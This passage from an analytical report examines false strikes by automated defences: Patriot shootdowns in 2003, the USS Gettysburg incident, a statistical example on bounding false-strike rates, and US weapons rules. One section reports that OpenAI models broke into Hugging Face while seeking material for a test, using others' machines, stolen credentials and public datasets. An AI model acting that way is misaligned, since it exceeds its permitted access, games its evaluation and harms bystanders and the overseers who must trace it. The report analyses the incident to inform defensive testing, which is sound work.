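The published accounts don't give the number of encounters in either exercise. Even so, if both errors in 2000 would have led to strikes, they are strong evidence that Patriot did not meet a limit such as the earlier 2.2 false strikes per million encounters. A system within that limit would have needed about 160,000 encounters to have even a 5% chance of making two or more false strikes, which is roughly four times the number of coalition sorties in the whole 2003 war.

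The weaknesses behind the two shootdowns had different histories:

| Weakness | What was known before the war | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misclassified tracks | Operational tests had found it | Developers did not fully fix it, and operator training left it out | Hawley |
| Friendly identification worked poorly | Many exercises had shown it | No robust fix | Defense Science Board |
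| Radars showed missiles that did not exist | A battery in Jordan had seen them | Units in Kuwait did not receive the warning | Riggs |
| Crews might not catch the software's errors | Nobody had tested it | Developers assumed that crews would compensate | Hawley |
| A Tornado's identification could fail without warning its crew | The inquiry cites no earlier knowledge | The Royal Air Force recommended a cockpit warning after the shootdown | Ministry of Defence |

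*Machine Failing* treats the false missile tracks as hard to discover during development, unlike the identification problems. That is plausible, since Riggs saw a trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, explain that he could not reproduce them on the system for practice. But soldiers in Kuwait were seeing false tracks before the invasion, and an officer was reporting them daily to higher command. Even if development tests could not have found the fault, the Army had time to warn pilots and other batteries.

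The Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the identification system. Hawley's partial explanation is that users did not press for better classification after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, and that developers tended to dismiss operators' difficulties as training problems that could wait. Most of those difficulties were never addressed. The Army required a repair plan for equipment faults found in tests, but not for faults in training. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the order of development, in which soldiers tried the system only near the end, when changing the design was expensive.

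The most important gap was the untested assumption that crews would catch the software's errors. Suppose software misclassifies 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000, and its developer expects crews to catch 99% of those errors. The expected false-strike rate is 1 in a million. If crews catch only half, the rate is 50 in a million, and testing the software alone would not reveal the difference.

After the war, the Army tested new software meant to correct many of these problems. Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. The crews were also poorly trained, and the testers rewrote many events to suit the crews' abilities. That made it hard to tell what the system could do or how it would perform in unexpected situations. A decade later, Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially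 when events departed from the script.

### Recent cases in which people identified the target

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s returning to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed. The cruiser's commanding officer decided to fire. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen.

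The sailors on watch did not know that the ship's friendly-identification system was faulty. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they had labelled the two jets "unknown", according to Marine Corps Times (2025). As with the Tornado, an undetected fault made a friendly aircraft's silence look suspicious. The Navy later found the identification problem on other ships and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

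Supervision was also too slow to help. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, but a watch officer in the carrier's group did not give the order to stop until almost five minutes after the first report.

Press reports attribute the loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 to a human pilot. Reports conflict on whether the people operating a counter-drone laser near El Paso, Texas, in February 2026 hit a balloon the first time they fired it. If they did, it was a false strike as defined here, though much less serious than the loss of the fighters. The loss of an F-16 on 4 December 2026 is too recent for an investigation to have established who or what was responsible.

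People made the identification on the Gettysburg and, according to the press reports, over Kuwait, so neither case can be used to estimate how often an AI would make the same mistake. Both are still useful for designing tests, because an AI that relied on the Gettysburg's faulty identification data would have had the same misleading evidence as the crew, though it might have used it better or worse.

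### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no hostile owner. They were looking for material that would help them solve the test they were taking. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, so its methods were less surprising than the fact that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

Even OpenAI, which owned the models, did not know at first that they were involved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. It was not until 20 July that OpenAI found evidence that its models were involved, and it said so publicly the next day.

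Hugging Face had detected the break-in with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. When its staff investigated, the safeguards of commercial models misclassified them as attackers and blocked their requests, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

Hugging Face's published response consisted mainly of repairs to its own systems. It closed the route the intruders had used, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt damaged machines. An automatic counterstrike would have needed an outside target, and most of the visible ones belonged to someone else:

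- The agents launched much of the attack from a program on Modal, a cloud computing service. Fortune (2026) reports that a Modal customer had left the program open to the internet and that Modal itself had not been breached.
- They stored files and stolen credentials in an account on another company's service. The account belonged to a user whose password was already exposed online.
- They sent some commands and results through public datasets on Hugging Face, so part of the trail led back to the victim.
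- They also used many temporary computing environments, which might have disappeared before a strike arrived.

An OpenAI server's name appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. A strike on that server would have come closer to the attacker, but other OpenAI research also relied on it.

Finding out who owned the launch point took much longer than an automatic system would have had to act. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July, two weeks after the disclosure. An unknown third party had set up the program under the name of CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

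A counterstrike hidden in text, like the one Mantis uses, would not require tracing the attacker, because the agent reads the text wherever it is running. But if the agent then runs a damaging command, it could do so on whichever machine it is using, which in this case might have been the Modal customer's.

A defensive AI that strikes back therefore has to recognise an attack and then choose the right machine. If testers score only recognition, they could count a strike on the Modal customer as a hit. When a red team routes attacks through bystanders' machines, testers also need to record who owns each machine the system chooses to strike.

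### What accident records leave out

Analysts know about all these cases because something went wrong. When a defence correctly holds fire, there is usually no inquiry or news story.

Riggs's reporting from 2003 describes two cases of such restraint, which is rarely documented. About 100 miles south of the battery that shot down the F/A-18, another Patriot crew's display showed a second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crew's officers had orders to launch, but they examined the flight data first and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down the first F/A-18 saw 15 missile tracks at once. It had authority to fire and had lost contact with its headquarters, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Army sources believed those tracks were friendly aircraft too.

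According to Riggs, the Army's official account of Patriot's performance did not mention these events or the hundreds of false missile tracks. The same war gives very different answers depending on which errors are counted:

| Errors counted | Number | Share that ended in a shootdown |
|---|---|---|
| The two shootdowns | 2 | 100% |
| Shootdowns and the 16 tracks on which crews held fire | 18 | 11% |
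| All false missile tracks, assuming there were 300 | 300 | 0.7% |

Counting only the shootdowns leaves out the mistakes that crews caught, which makes every misclassification look fatal and the software look more accurate than it was. If the batteries had fired on all 18 tracks, and each counted as a false strike, Patriot's precision would have been 9 in 27, or 33%, instead of 82%. A developer who wants to remove the crew cannot use the accident record of a supervised system to predict how the software would perform alone.

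A period without accidents can be misleading too. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot hit no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it did not fire again either. American Homefront Project (2025) describes accidental shootdowns as rare and puts the last one before the Gettysburg's in 1988, when the USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner. We can't judge reliability from that 36-year gap unless we know how often ships had to decide whether to fire. In the 14 months before the Gettysburg fired, the Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times.

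Some false strikes are probably missing from the records as well. A fighter jet's crew and squadron will ask what happened, but a stray balloon may have nobody to report its loss, and a company may never learn that a defence disabled its customer's AI agent.

Official summaries can also leave out causes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg shootdown to too little joint training, the crew's failure to challenge mistakes, and poor cohesion in the carrier's group. It does not mention the faulty identification system described in the full investigation. Someone classifying accidents from such summaries would record this one as human error alone.

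Even the pattern of ignored warnings may be exaggerated. When testers find a fault and engineers fix it in time, there is no accident to investigate. Hawley warned of the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later said the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. People are more likely to remember that warning than one about a failure that never occurred.

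Accidents can still disprove a claim that something cannot happen. Before 2003, Patriot's users believed it would not confuse aircraft with missiles, and one shootdown proved them wrong. The cases also suggest specific tests, such as disabling an aircraft's identification without telling its crew or the battery, or running two radars close together. But operators can estimate a false-strike rate only if they record every encounter, including those in which the system or its crew held fire. Riggs reports that none of the data recorders were working in the Patriot battalion that shot down the F/A-18.

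## Deciding on deployment when part of the risk is unmeasured

Accident records leave out most encounters in which a defence correctly held fire, but a developer can record these before deployment by running the system silently, with its strikes disabled.

In this invented example, a system shoots down small drones that attack power stations, and its operators want to use it at 20 stations. About 2,000 harmless drones a year fly near each station, mostly belonging to delivery firms, surveyors and hobbyists. The operators expect ten attacking drones a year at each station if a conflict begins. They will accept one false strike per station per year, or 5 in 10,000 encounters with harmless drones. A fixed lock stops the system from firing near crewed aircraft. That lock would need its own, much stricter limit, so the example covers only drones.

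### Silent running

The developer runs the system silently at all 20 stations during six months of peace. It encounters 20,000 harmless drones and never decides to strike one, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its rate of wrongful strike decisions for such drones is about 1.5 in 10,000. This is the strongest evidence in the example because the drones, weather and sensors are all real.

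Silent running provides little evidence about how the system treats hostile drones, since few appear in peacetime. If two appeared and the system chose to strike both, its true hit rate could still be as low as 22%, because a system with that rate would choose to strike both about 5% of the time.

A trial without real strikes can't show how people would react to one. An attacker who loses no drones has no reason to disguise them as delivery drones. After the first real strike, careful hobbyists would probably stay away, so a larger share of the remaining harmless drones would be lost or faulty. In use, the system's own interceptors and falling wreckage would also appear on its radar.

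### Writing the claim

The developer needs other evidence for the conditions that silent running missed, and the final claim should keep each kind of evidence separate.

| Basis of the rate | Result | Upper bound per 10,000 | Share of harmless encounters in use | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bystanders | 0 strikes in 20,000 | 1.5 | 94% | Ordinary traffic stays as it was in the trial |
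| Simulation of jamming | 40 strikes in 100,000 | 8 | 3% | The simulated rate is within a factor of two of the real one |
| Stand-ins attacking nearby | 1 strike in 3,000 | 16 | 2% | Real attackers behave like the eight drone families tested |
| Untested share | 0 of 20 held-out kinds struck | 1,390 | 1% | New kinds of drone are no harder than the held-out ones |

The shares are the developer's forecast for a year of conflict. The developer doubled the simulated rate of 4 in 10,000 because live checks had confirmed the simulator only to within a factor of two. For the last row, the developer removed 20 kinds of harmless drone from the training data, one at a time, and tested the system on each. If the system treats all drones of one kind alike, this amounts to 20 trials, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

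Weighting each bound by its share gives

0.94 × 1.5 + 0.03 × 8 + 0.02 × 16 + 0.01 × 1,390 ≈ 16 in 10,000

or 3.2 false strikes a year at each station, about three times the limit. The untested 1% of encounters contributes 14 of the 16. Another 20,000 error-free encounters in silent running would lower the total only to about 15, whereas holding out 60 kinds of drone instead of 20 would lower it to about 7. Meeting the limit this way would take about 100 kinds. A developer who reported only the silent-running result would have appeared to pass easily.

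### Choices when the claim falls short

The operators could restrict when the system may fire. Suppose the authorities close the airspace around the stations to civilian drones at night, when 10% of harmless encounters and 60% of attacks occur. Firing only at night cuts the harmless encounters in which the system could fire from 2,000 to 200 a year at each station. The drones that still fly are more unusual, so the untested share might double to 2%. That would raise the bound to about 30 in 10,000, or at most about 0.6 false strikes a year at each station. But the system would no longer stop daytime attacks. If it hits real attackers at the 90% rate it achieved against stand-ins, it would stop 54 of every 100 instead of 90. Limits on place or target type involve the same tradeoff. If the system may fire only at drones above a certain weight, for example, attackers can send lighter ones.

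Another choice is to allow only reversible actions, such as jamming a drone's radio link so that it lands. The system might still act against 3.2 harmless drones a year at each station, but most owners would get their drone back undamaged unless it landed on a busy road. If 30% of attacking drones fly without a radio link, jamming stops 63% of all attacking drones. On a computer network, the equivalent is suspending a client's connection instead of damaging its machine.

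The operators could also require a person to approve each strike. The developer then has to test the person and the machine together, because people may trust software they are supposed to check, as Patriot crews did. The system rarely proposes a false strike, so the testers have to insert some. With ten attackers and up to 3.2 false proposals a year, roughly a quarter of all proposals could be false. The testers therefore mix 200 false proposals, most of them involving unfamiliar drones, with about 570 correct ones. A higher share of false proposals would make the people approving strikes more suspicious than in real use.

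Suppose the operators approve 24 of the 200 false proposals. The upper bound on their approval rate is about 16.5%, which cuts the false-strike bound from 16 to 2.6 in 10,000. They also approve 95% of the correct proposals, but the delay lets 10% of attackers get through, so the system stops about 77 of every 100 attackers (90 × 0.95 × 0.9).

| Choice | Upper bound on false strikes per station per year | Attackers stopped per 100 |
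|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3.2 | 90 |
| Night only | 0.6 | 54 |
| Jamming only | 3.2, mostly reversible | 63 |
| Human approval | 0.5 | 77 |
| No deployment | 0 | 0 |

Human approval is the best choice here, because it meets the limit and stops more attackers than firing only at night. The result combines four statistical bounds, each with 95% confidence, so in the worst case it carries only 80%. Recalculating each at 99% raises the bound to 0.9 false strikes a year, which is still within the limit. The developer could then write:

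With an operator approving each strike, version 3 will strike at most 2.6 in 10,000 harmless drones at these 20 stations, or about one per station every two years. Unfamiliar drones account for 2.3 of the 2.6. This bound applies if unfamiliar drones make up no more than 1% of harmless traffic, jamming affects no more than 3%, attackers resemble the eight drone families in the trials, and operators check proposals as carefully in use as they did in the test.

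### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can test such a claim with five questions:

- What counts as one encounter? Here it is one drone, from first radar contact until it leaves. Counting every radar sweep would turn 20,000 encounters into millions without adding evidence.
- Which bystanders did the trials include? Six months of silent running from April to September would miss snow and winter darkness, and police drones might appear only in an emergency.
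- How many independent sites and opponent families were there? If outcomes at one station have a correlation of just 0.001, the 20,000 encounters are worth only about 10,000. The silent-running bound doubles to 3 in 10,000, and the final bound rises from 2.6 to 2.9. With eight attacker families, the chance that a ninth causes trouble could be as high as 31%.
- What did the developer tune on the test data? If the developer set the firing threshold using the first three months of recordings, only the last three months count as a test.
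- What has changed since? A software update, a new radar or a new delivery company could each invalidate a row of the table.

### Updating the estimate and withdrawing permission

Once the system is in use, its operators should replace the forecast shares with the observed ones. They can also move a kind of drone out of the untested row once they have enough encounters with it. If unfamiliar drones make up more than about 2% of harmless traffic, the bound exceeds the limit, and permission to strike should be suspended even if no false strike has happened.

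The operators also need to decide beforehand how many false strikes will end permission. Commanders improvised a safeguard after Patriot's first shootdown in 2003, and it soon failed. The 20 stations together meet about 10,000 harmless drones every three months. Because every station runs the same software, the operators might suspend the system everywhere after a third false strike within three months. If the true rate is at the limit of 5 in 10,000, this rule has an 88% chance of suspending the system within that period. If the rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is about 1%. Acting on the second false strike raises these figures to 96% and 9%. A wrongful suspension leaves the stations undefended, so the operators have to take that into account when they choose the number.

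A log of rejected proposals would reveal a worsening system sooner than a count of wrecked drones, because at the approval rate in the example, operators would reject about seven false proposals for each one they approved.

Some military projects may lack such monitoring. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

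### What US rules require in late 2026

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt, and further testing when the software changes. It sets no maximum false-strike rate, although it makes one official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The directive states that reducing unintended engagements does not mean never engaging a target.

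The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. The power-station system would probably not need this review if the US military ran it. The directive exempts weapons that fire only at targets an operator has selected. It also exempts weapons that defend staffed sites against fast or massed attacks by drones or missiles, provided an operator supervises them and can intervene. Both kinds still need testing. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a program that hacks back at an intruder.

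Testers must also show that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, but each correction weakens the evidence from earlier trials. If the weapon originally needed a senior review, it needs another after any substantial change in the algorithms, the setting, the targets or the opponent's expected countermeasures.

When the department buys or modifies a weapon, lawyers must check that it complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places a similar duty on the protocol's parties, which do not include the United States. A legal reviewer can use the developer's claim to judge whether the weapon can distinguish its targets in the conditions where commanders plan to use it.

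The directive may have changed already or may change soon. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department had issued one by early December. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would manage them if it shortened testing. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The repository could supply some of the cases that accident records leave out.

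In its February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense accepts that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in input, and developers modify the systems quickly. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and adding mathematical proofs where possible. It advises test teams but sets no pass mark.

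The Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing* reproduces the firmer rules for operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a weapon in realistic conditions. Initial operational testing cannot rely on simulation alone, and a contractor that helped develop the weapon cannot help set the criteria for judging it. The Pentagon's independent test office must approve in writing the test plan for any programme on its oversight list.

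That office has lost much of its capacity. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 in May 2025, and that staffing stood at 45 that September. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. By February 2026 it covered only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route. Staff also described gaps in their expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can make false strikes more likely. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff said the losses raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, though the audit did not identify a case of this. Outside reviewers will also have less information, because *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing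 reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had stopped publishing its weapons testing reports.

### Whether unmeasured risk should bar deployment

One view is that nobody should deploy a weapon when most of its risk is unmeasured. In the power-station example, the result depends mainly on a 1% share that the developer estimated but could not test. The people who bear the risk did not agree to it, and every copy of the system would make the same mistake. Human Rights Watch (2023) has called for national laws and a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, although its case does not depend on this statistical argument.

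The opposing view is that unanswered attacks also kill bystanders. Hegseth made a related argument about national security in January 2026, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Recording that risk is reasonable, but a commander can weigh it fairly only against an equally careful record of false strikes.

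In the example, resolving the disagreement depends on how many attackers each station faces. If a false strike harms bystanders as much as an attacking drone that gets through, the system prevents more harm than it causes when it stops more attackers than it makes false strikes. With human approval, it makes at most 0.5 false strikes a year at each station and stops 77% of attackers, so it breaks even at no more than about 0.7 attackers a year. If it struck every unfamiliar drone whenever the operators let it, it would make up to 3.4 false strikes a year and break even at about 4.4 attackers. Deployment would still be justified at the expected ten attackers a year. At one a year, the decision would depend on how the system treats unfamiliar drones, which the developer knows least about.

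Both figures assume that unfamiliar drones make up 1% of harmless traffic. If an opponent could raise that share to 10%, the worst case would be about 33 false strikes a year, and the break-even point would rise to about 43 attackers. The calculation also assumes that killing a bystander is no worse than failing to save one, which many people reject.

The harm from each kind of error matters as much as its rate. Suppose the same system, with the same error rates, defended an airport, where a false strike could kill 200 people on an airliner and an attacking drone that got through would kill one person on average. The break-even point would rise from 0.7 attackers a year to nearly 140.
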